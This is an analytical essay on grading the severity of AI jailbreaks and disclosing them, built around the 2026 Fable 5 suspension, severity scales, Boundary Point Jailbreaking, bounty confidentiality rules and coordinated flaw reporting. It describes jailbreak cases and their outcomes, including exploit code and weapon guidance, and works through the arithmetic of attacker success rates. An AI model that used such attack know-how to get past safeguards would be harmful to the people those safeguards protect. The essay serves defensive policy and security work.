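Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak. But the model's system card disclosed a jailbreak that AISI had developed within hours and extended to multi-step work within days. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on launch day that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Both statements could be true, but a reader told only that no universal jailbreak had been found would have had too much confidence in the safeguards.

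Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Security teams often use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can use it too.

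On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

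David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible" partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. These are good reasons to believe that the bypass worked and that others might find it, but they don't show how much an adversary would gain.

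Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that they involved prompts designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic's fullest reply, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same proof of concept. This is strong evidence that Amazon's results would have given an attacker very little. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which someone might have used to look for harder flaws that the other models would miss. Anthropic says the technique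 exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes involve only the flaws in Amazon's report.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover new variants of the technique. The classifier also blocks more benign requests during routine coding, which is easier to justify if the bypass was severe. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

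The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but the dispute over who had been right remained unsettled. Officials had received the repair they said they wanted, and Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had involved only routine defensive work.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. The company distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

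- A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within the safety margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic typically considers these low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

On 30 June, Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in the minor category. AISI's jailbreak is hard to place in that category because Davies described the answers it extracted as malicious.

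The three categories, minor, narrow harmful and universal, combine harm with breadth. The first two differ in how harmful the result is, and the last two differ in how much the jailbreak unlocks. A technique that unlocked everything in the safety margin and nothing beyond it would be broad but nearly harmless, so none of the three names describes it well.

A wider safety margin also creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks. If a developer starts blocking a harmless kind of request, anyone who then gets an answer has bypassed a safeguard, even though the same answer was freely available before. Simply counting jailbreaks would therefore make a cautious developer look worse than a careless one.

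### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the first days of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a more detailed scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What graders estimate | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
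| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

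The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that only an expert in prompting can use might still produce work that impresses experienced hackers, in which case it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

Graders add the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

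Under the zero rule, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, and graders don't score the other axes. Under the floor rule, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough on its own to justify it, because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak is more severe when combined with other unfixed flaws.

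According to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026), Anthropic's example for CJS-4, the top of the scale, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Its example for CJS-0, the bottom, is a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) says Anthropic already uses the framework to assess submissions to its bug bounty for cyber jailbreaks.

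### Log4Shell and the comparison with CVSS

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a real flaw in the widely used software component Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw lets attackers run virtually any code on an affected system, and about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

In a hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so the capability gain is large and the graders go on to score the other axes. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, which could make the total misleadingly low. The graders could then use the floor rule to raise the level, because the jailbreak had revealed a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

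If someone used a jailbreak to get the same result from a model today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would therefore be CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but other tools can now do it too.

Log4Shell itself scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws. This is compatible with the CJS score because CVSS rates the flaw, which is still dangerous on any unpatched computer, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have.

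Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's four criteria as a starting point but warns against repeating mistakes that organisations made with CVSS. Many used its scores alone to decide what to fix first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. Security teams now have other tools for this, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure that takes more factors into account.

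The CJS axes have a similar gap, since they don't cover what the jailbroken model has access to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

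### Grading the Amazon bypass on two scales

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different scale while Fable 5 was still unavailable. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) wants the US government to assess each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality is whether it works for one prompt, for many in a domain, or across several domains.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or long tasks that the model carries out by itself.
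- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, given what people can already get elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Amazon's bypass can be a test case for both scales. The grades below are rough because they rely on Anthropic's account and press reports rather than on Amazon's findings.

| CNAS axis | CNAS grade | Nearest CJS axis | CJS grade |
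|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Fairly low: several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task | Breadth | Above zero, for the same reason |
| Depth | Unclear: Amazon used "a series of prompts" | None | None |
| Unlocks | Low: weaker models got the same results | Capability gain | Zero |
| Diffusion | Uncertain: one skilled team reported it, but the technique was reportedly simple | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Possibly high on both |

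On Anthropic's scale, the result is CJS-0, because the zero for capability gain overrides everything else. CNAS has no formula for combining its axes, so its result is the list of four grades. The list is more informative, since an official can see from it that the depth is unclear and that the technique may be easy to reproduce. But CNAS doesn't specify what response each combination of grades calls for, and a single level is easier to tie to a deadline or an emergency procedure.

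This assumes that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair. If the technique could have exposed flaws that no other available model could find, the grade for unlocks would rise and the zero rule would no longer apply. Officials and Anthropic could therefore have agreed on every other axis and still reached opposite conclusions. Testers could have investigated this by trying Amazon's technique on harder targets.

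AISI's jailbreak shows why depth should have its own axis. The jailbreak was extended from single questions to multi-step work, which CNAS would record as greater depth. On the CJS scale, the extension would count only if graders decided that it increased the capability gain or the breadth.

### Measuring severity against available tools

There is a good case for using available tools as the baseline. If a free scanner finds the same flaw as an AI model, withdrawing the model does little to stop attackers and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Without a baseline, a developer might also spend weeks repairing a bypass that no competent attacker needs.

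The baseline, however, rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* covers Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. In 410 attempts to attack the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos produced 56. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's trained refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

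A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write such exploits might therefore have scored high for capability gain in June and much lower by the autumn, even though Fable 5 hadn't changed. The lower score would help a developer choose which bypass to repair first. But someone following the scores over time might wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen, when more people could now write exploits. Running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power, so not everyone can use it. By Mitchell's account, a jailbreak can still count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attacker needs.

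The baseline can also let several developers excuse the same problem. Suppose people can get the same dangerous help only by jailbreaking either of two models. Each developer can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other's model gives the same help. Fixing one model would achieve little, but fixing both would make the help unavailable. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest models. A company's past releases can also lower the severity of a bypass in its newest model. In Anthropic's comparison, five of the eight named models that reproduced the proof of concept were earlier Claude models.

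0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks, and its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the results are. A technique that worked on ten companies' models would score higher for affecting all ten, but on Anthropic's CJS scale this could lower the score for each model, because an attacker could get the same help from the other nine. 0DIN's approach suits someone looking for weaknesses that the whole industry shares, while Anthropic's suits a single company deciding how urgently to act.

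### Adding the axes

Adding scores looks arbitrary at first, because harm seems to depend on multiplication. A jailbreak that helps twice as much on each task and reaches twice as many attackers could do about four times the damage. Let g stand for the capability gain, b for breadth, w for ease of weaponization and d for discoverability, each measured as an ordinary quantity instead of a score. A simple model of the expected harm H would be

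H = g × b × w × d, so log H = log g + log b + log w + log d.

If each axis score is the logarithm of the underlying quantity, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the quantities. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit. The zero rule is then necessary because when g is zero, the harm in this model is also zero, and zero has no logarithm, so a sum of scores can't represent it.

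Adding the scores works only if one extra point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same amount, and Anthropic gives no evidence for this in its draft. For example, if every axis ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes would total 7, and so would one that scored 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first gives expert-level help to a few skilled people with a narrow aim, and the second gives slight help to many people. An electricity company would probably worry more about the first, and the owner of a small online shop about the second.

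The axes also overlap. A technique that works on the first try is usually easier to find than one that takes a hundred tries, so the same property can raise two scores.

Discoverability is also a problem because it can change overnight. A dangerous jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, then scores the maximum as soon as someone publishes it. The total therefore combines how dangerous the jailbreak is with how likely attackers are to have it now. A developer who looked only at the total might delay fixing a dangerous jailbreak because few people knew about it.

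Under the floor rule, graders can correct a total that is too low but not one that is too high. They may not be able to correct a mistaken zero for capability gain, because a zero there ends the scoring and Anthropic doesn't explain whether graders can still raise a jailbreak from CJS-0. The person who scores capability gain therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

### Who should do the grading

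Developers have practical advantages in grading jailbreaks because they can compare a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards and see how the classifiers responded. But they also benefit from low grades. Just before the suspension, Anthropic had filed documents for its stock market listing, and a severe jailbreak would have been bad news for investors. That doesn't make its assessment wrong, and Techzine agrees in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the bypass was minor at most, though it admits it knows little about the details. Techzine is more critical of Anthropic's attempt to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow.

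Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will have the same credibility problem as the scores software vendors give their own flaws. It would prefer the scale to be owned by an independent organisation such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Representatives of NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are too, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' control without excluding them.

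CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it on models from different companies. In June, this could have given both sides an independent answer to their main disagreement. But governments can have conflicts of interest too. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this was connected to the export order. An official grade would be more convincing if the evaluators published their reasoning and the models they used for comparison.

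FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that independent grading is technically feasible, although the leaderboard measures what a jailbreak costs rather than how much harm it could do. Getting access to models is harder. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Outside graders can test a public model as any customer can, but without special access they can't measure how close a jailbreak comes to the model's full ability.

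### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity and compares jailbreaks with the tools available at the time. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar, but does not confirm that Anthropic helped to write the new one.

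The Forum scores each of its four axes from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up a severity rating, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood rating. Graders then add the two ratings. Readers who see both ratings can distinguish a dangerous jailbreak that few people could use from a weak one that anyone could use, but they can't do this from a single CJS level.

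The Forum also changed what the highest score for capability gain means. In Anthropic's draft, it means expert-level results or a significant acceleration of experts' work. In the Forum's version, it means the jailbroken model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards. Testers can measure this more directly, by running the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on the model without safeguards. But a weak model with no effective safeguards could meet that standard without helping an expert, so testers still need the comparison with other tools.

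Capability gain remains the most important axis, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain here too. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. None of the framework's four axes directly covers what a jailbroken model has access to. According to Kumari in *Explained* (2026), Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, says the severity of an incident should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions. On that view, the same jailbreak could deserve a different grade at each company that uses the model.

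## How much to publish, to whom and when

Once a developer knows that an attack still works and how severe it is, it has to decide whom to tell. Publishing everything would give attackers a working tool, but customers and other developers would stay exposed to a weakness they don't know about if the developer published nothing. Most of the real options involve releasing some facts about the attack and withholding others, or telling some people earlier or in more detail.

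### Levels of detail and audiences

If the quiz assistant gives away answers in a teacher's marking guide, the school could tell parents only that pupils can still get answers out of the assistant. It could add that the assistant fails when a pupil asks for the same content in another form, or that this worked in 30 of 50 tries. It could also explain how to write such a request, or print one that works.

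| Level of detail | What the reader learns | Who can use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some attack still works | The public and customers, to avoid treating the safeguards as complete |
| Class | Why the defence fails | Customers, to add their own checks; other developers, to test their models for the same weakness |
| Measured success | How often the attack works, at what cost and under what conditions | Customers and governments, to judge the risk |
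| Method | How to carry out the attack | Developers who have to repair it, and government testers who check the repair |
| Working example | A prompt or program that works immediately | The same people, to reproduce the attack and retest it |

Very few people need a method or a working example for defence, but both are very useful to attackers. The other three levels mostly help people decide how much to trust a system.

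The hardest decision is how much to tell customers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. Many companies may therefore need a warning, but a developer can't expect thousands of customers to keep a secret. Anything it sends to all of them is effectively public, so the developer should include only details it is willing to publish.

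### The release of Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026 AISI disclosed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that had succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that both companies had at least six weeks' notice. Before publication, both replicated the attack with AISI's help and started work on mitigations. AISI published the attack's class, its measured success and an outline of the method, but withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm.

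The researchers tested whether withholding these details made a difference by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. They concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post that accompanied the paper, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with assistance. Other publishers could run the same check instead of guessing what readers could do. Several weeks is only a delay, though, and a well-funded group could spend that long on it.

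AISI also recommended that defenders use batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, because defences that judge one interaction at a time are hard to strengthen enough against this attack. Operators of quite different AI systems can act on that advice without knowing how the attack works.

AISI ran the attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flagged requests. The post mentions this in a footnote, but it deserved more prominence because it matters a great deal to customers judging how worried to be.

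AISI published after both companies had developed specific mitigations, but while it was still working with them to improve and test their defences. The paper gives three reasons for not waiting. First, the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it, and everyone who depends on classifier defences should know this. Second, the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. Third, defenders need batch-level monitoring, which is something concrete they can build.

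### The argument for disclosure

AISI's reasons are a version of a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. People who rely on a system need to know its weak points.
2. Naming a class of attack helps attackers very little.
3. Secrecy about an attack doesn't last.
4. Publication speeds up repair.

If all four claims were always true, developers should publish at least the class of every attack that still succeeds. But each claim has exceptions, which affect how much to publish and when.

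A company that uses an AI model makes its own security decisions, such as whether to connect the model to its payment system. To make them, it needs to know which classes of attack still succeed and how often, but not how to carry them out. If it knows that prompt injections often succeed when the model uses a browser, it can keep a model that browses away from the payment system. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals can manage with much less information, just as a bank's customers trust inspectors to check the vault and don't ask for a list of its flaws.

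Naming a weak attack class helps attackers little if they can keep trying without penalty, because they can find it by trying every class. In the earlier example of a model with ten attack classes, knowing the weak one raised an attacker's success rate from 6% to 60%. An attacker who didn't know it could try each class five times, making 50 attempts in total, and have a 99% chance of at least one success in the weak class (1 − 0.4⁵). Naming the class therefore saves this attacker about 45 attempts, which matters more if the developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests.

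The calculation also assumes that the attacker already knows how to carry out an attack in every class. The name "Boundary Point Jailbreaking" revealed little because most of the difficulty was in the execution, but a class name such as "the assistant reveals answers if asked for a marking guide" describes almost the whole method. A developer can check how much a proposed description reveals by giving it to testers who haven't seen the attack and timing how long they take to reproduce it.

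How long a secret lasts depends on how many people are looking and how hard the attack is to find. Suppose N groups are searching, and each has a chance q of finding the attack in any month, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has found it after t months is

(1 − q)^(N × t).

If 20 groups each had a 1% chance per month of finding an attack, it would have about a 30% chance of staying secret for six months. With only two groups, the chance would be 89%. These figures are invented, but they show why the premise that others will find an attack independently is much stronger for attacks that take little effort to develop. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that Gleave's research had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public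 techniques. Keeping any one of those secret would protect nobody. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took AISI months to develop, so its secrecy might have lasted longer, and the statement that attackers were probably exploring similar ideas is a judgement rather than an observation. A developer relying on secrecy can't tell when it has ended, because a criminal who finds the same attack won't announce it.

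A private report may be enough to get a flaw fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were working on defences against Boundary Point Jailbreaking before the public heard of it. But they knew that publication was coming, so the case doesn't show how fast they would have moved without a deadline. Other private reports have achieved little. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience with one company, but a researcher with no prospect of publishing has little leverage when a company doesn't respond.

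When nobody knows how to fix a vulnerability, publishing it can't speed up the repair. The case for publishing then depends on whether readers can protect themselves in some other way, such as with batch-level monitoring.

Together, the premises support a default in which evaluators tell the developer about the attack first and give a publication date. On that date, they disclose the attack's existence, class and measured success to the public. They share the method and working examples only with people who will use them to fix or test systems. Evaluators should depart from this default when naming the class would reveal the method and no defence is ready.

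### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security adopted a similar default after long disputes between researchers and vendors. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay, usually a few months. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports since 1988. It arranges repairs with the affected vendors, helps keep the flaw confidential in the meantime, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard as the main strength of the arrangement.

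The system works well because a typical software flaw is in an identifiable piece of code, and a patch removes it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to pin down because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. The finder and the developer may not even agree whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw.

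Deciding when to publish is also difficult if the fix may have missed some variants of the reported jailbreak. Attackers will start looking for those variants if the finder publishes the class of attack as soon as the developer announces a fix, but a finder who waits until no variant works may never publish.

Choosing when to publish is harder when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose it affects four developers. Three need two, five and twelve weeks to respond, and the fourth never answers. Publishing after two weeks would expose the customers of the other three, and waiting for everyone would mean never publishing. Setting a date in advance avoids both outcomes, although it can't protect people who use downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

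A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update the safeguards for every customer at once, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. The delay before publishing an attack could therefore be shorter for such models than for software, if the developer already has a fix.

UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 joint post with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how to adapt the practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the post's principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before the programme opens. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through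 unique identifiers.

The post also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. It left several questions for further research, including how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how public the programmes should be. Companies have since drafted severity scales but still disagree about the other two questions.

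### Which companies accept reports

Coordinated disclosure needs someone to receive the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The sample is broad, and many of the companies sell data-science platforms rather than chatbots. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI issues.

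A company with a reporting channel may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks came up 11 times in these policies, and the vendor accepted them in three (27%). For model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's model, vendors accepted nine out of ten. The numbers are small, but the difference makes commercial sense, because extraction takes the company's own property, while a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product.

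Vendors most often excluded AI issues because they saw no demonstrable security impact, or because the model was behaving as expected. Some couldn't reproduce the problem consistently, and others said no direct fix was possible. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The point about sessions suits a programme designed to protect one customer from another, but it fits poorly when a user gets the model to help plan harm to someone else.

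Google has also said more generally that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google prefers to receive reports through the feedback buttons in its products, which record the model version and the user's context. Its safety teams need this information to diagnose the behaviour and then do long-term training across the whole model.

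Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and they got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A better form could collect both the method and the technical details, so Google's point about information is a reason to improve the forms rather than to exclude jailbreaks.

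Its doubts about rewards are more persuasive. If a developer can't fully repair a class of jailbreaks, paying for each report may attract an endless supply of slight variations. But a company can accept reports without paying for them, as about 16% of the companies in the survey do for vulnerabilities in general.

### What confidentiality agreements forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biological jailbreaks on condition that the finder keeps them confidential. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may publish the data they submit.

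OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer all five test questions. Its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The programme has since moved to GPT-5.6 and takes applications continuously, but OpenAI still requires participants to sign an agreement.

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Participants see questions about biological threats and may find a working attack, which could do serious harm if it leaked before the developer fixed it. The questions also become less useful as a test once people can prepare for them. These reasons apply to methods, working examples and test questions, but they are much weaker for a general description of a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed.

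Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the agreements have no end date, and that participants can't be sure they may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. They want agreements to keep covering prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

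Their other complaint is that companies grade the submissions themselves. Anthropic decides what to pay at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric, so a participant whose report it rejects can't check the decision. Confidentiality makes this worse, because the participant can't publish the finding for others to judge either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric and a right of appeal to an outside expert. The company could overrule the expert, but would have to include each such case in published statistics.

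Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from looser terms. But Anthropic already offers such terms in an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the model was suspended. They say anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with the company, and report it to other vendors.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently because the government pressured it over the cyber ones. Another, better reason may be that a software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no similar fix for a published weapon recipe. That justifies stricter secrecy about the answers a biological jailbreak produces, but not about the jailbreak's existence.

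Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, so the claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is slightly too strong. But the policy also excludes jailbreaks from its scope, so it is unclear whether someone who reports one is covered by its promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

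### Liability as a reason not to know

A developer may have a legal incentive to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company that documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for later negligence suits against it. They suggest that this could help explain why some reporters get no reply, although they accept that short-staffed or disorganised safety teams could also explain it.

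Liability could also encourage developers to investigate warnings. A company that received a detailed warning and did nothing may look more negligent in court than one that investigated, and even an automated reply is evidence that the warning arrived. Which effect is stronger depends on the law. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm linked to the most advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI later backed away from its support. A narrower law could protect developers only when they investigate and repair the flaws people report to them. Developers would then have no legal reason to avoid learning about flaws, and those who ignored reports could still be held liable.

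Fear of liability also discourages companies from telling each other about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum therefore wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents. Its members would gain from that separation, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that has to file an official report every time it warns a competitor will send fewer warnings.

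### One report for many developers

At present, the person who finds a flaw has to warn every affected company. Anthropic asks researchers whose finding affects several AI services to report it separately to each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems and found that their forms have between 7 and 53 fields and that only three allow anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who reports to only one company may therefore leave the others exposed.

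The main attempt to fix this began with *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which argued that AI needs a process like the one for software vulnerabilities, but adapted to machine learning and broad enough to include harms that aren't security problems. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025), a paper with 34 authors, called for legal protection for researchers and shared infrastructure for reports. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure has not become a mandatory standard for companies. Its ideas survive mostly in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Longpre, Ghosh and others built.

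A person who uses FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the person fills in between six and 30 fields. The tool turns the answers into a standard report that computers can process, and the person chooses who should get it.

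Staff at CERT/CC, one of the possible recipients, can review a report, arrange disclosure with every affected vendor and give the flaw a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. This would bring jailbreaks into a disclosure system that has been running for decades, but most of this was still planned when the tool came out. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version released on 1 July as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations.

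Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking it before the repair, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A coordinator could reduce this risk by testing the attack on each developer's model and sending the method only to developers whose models fail the test.

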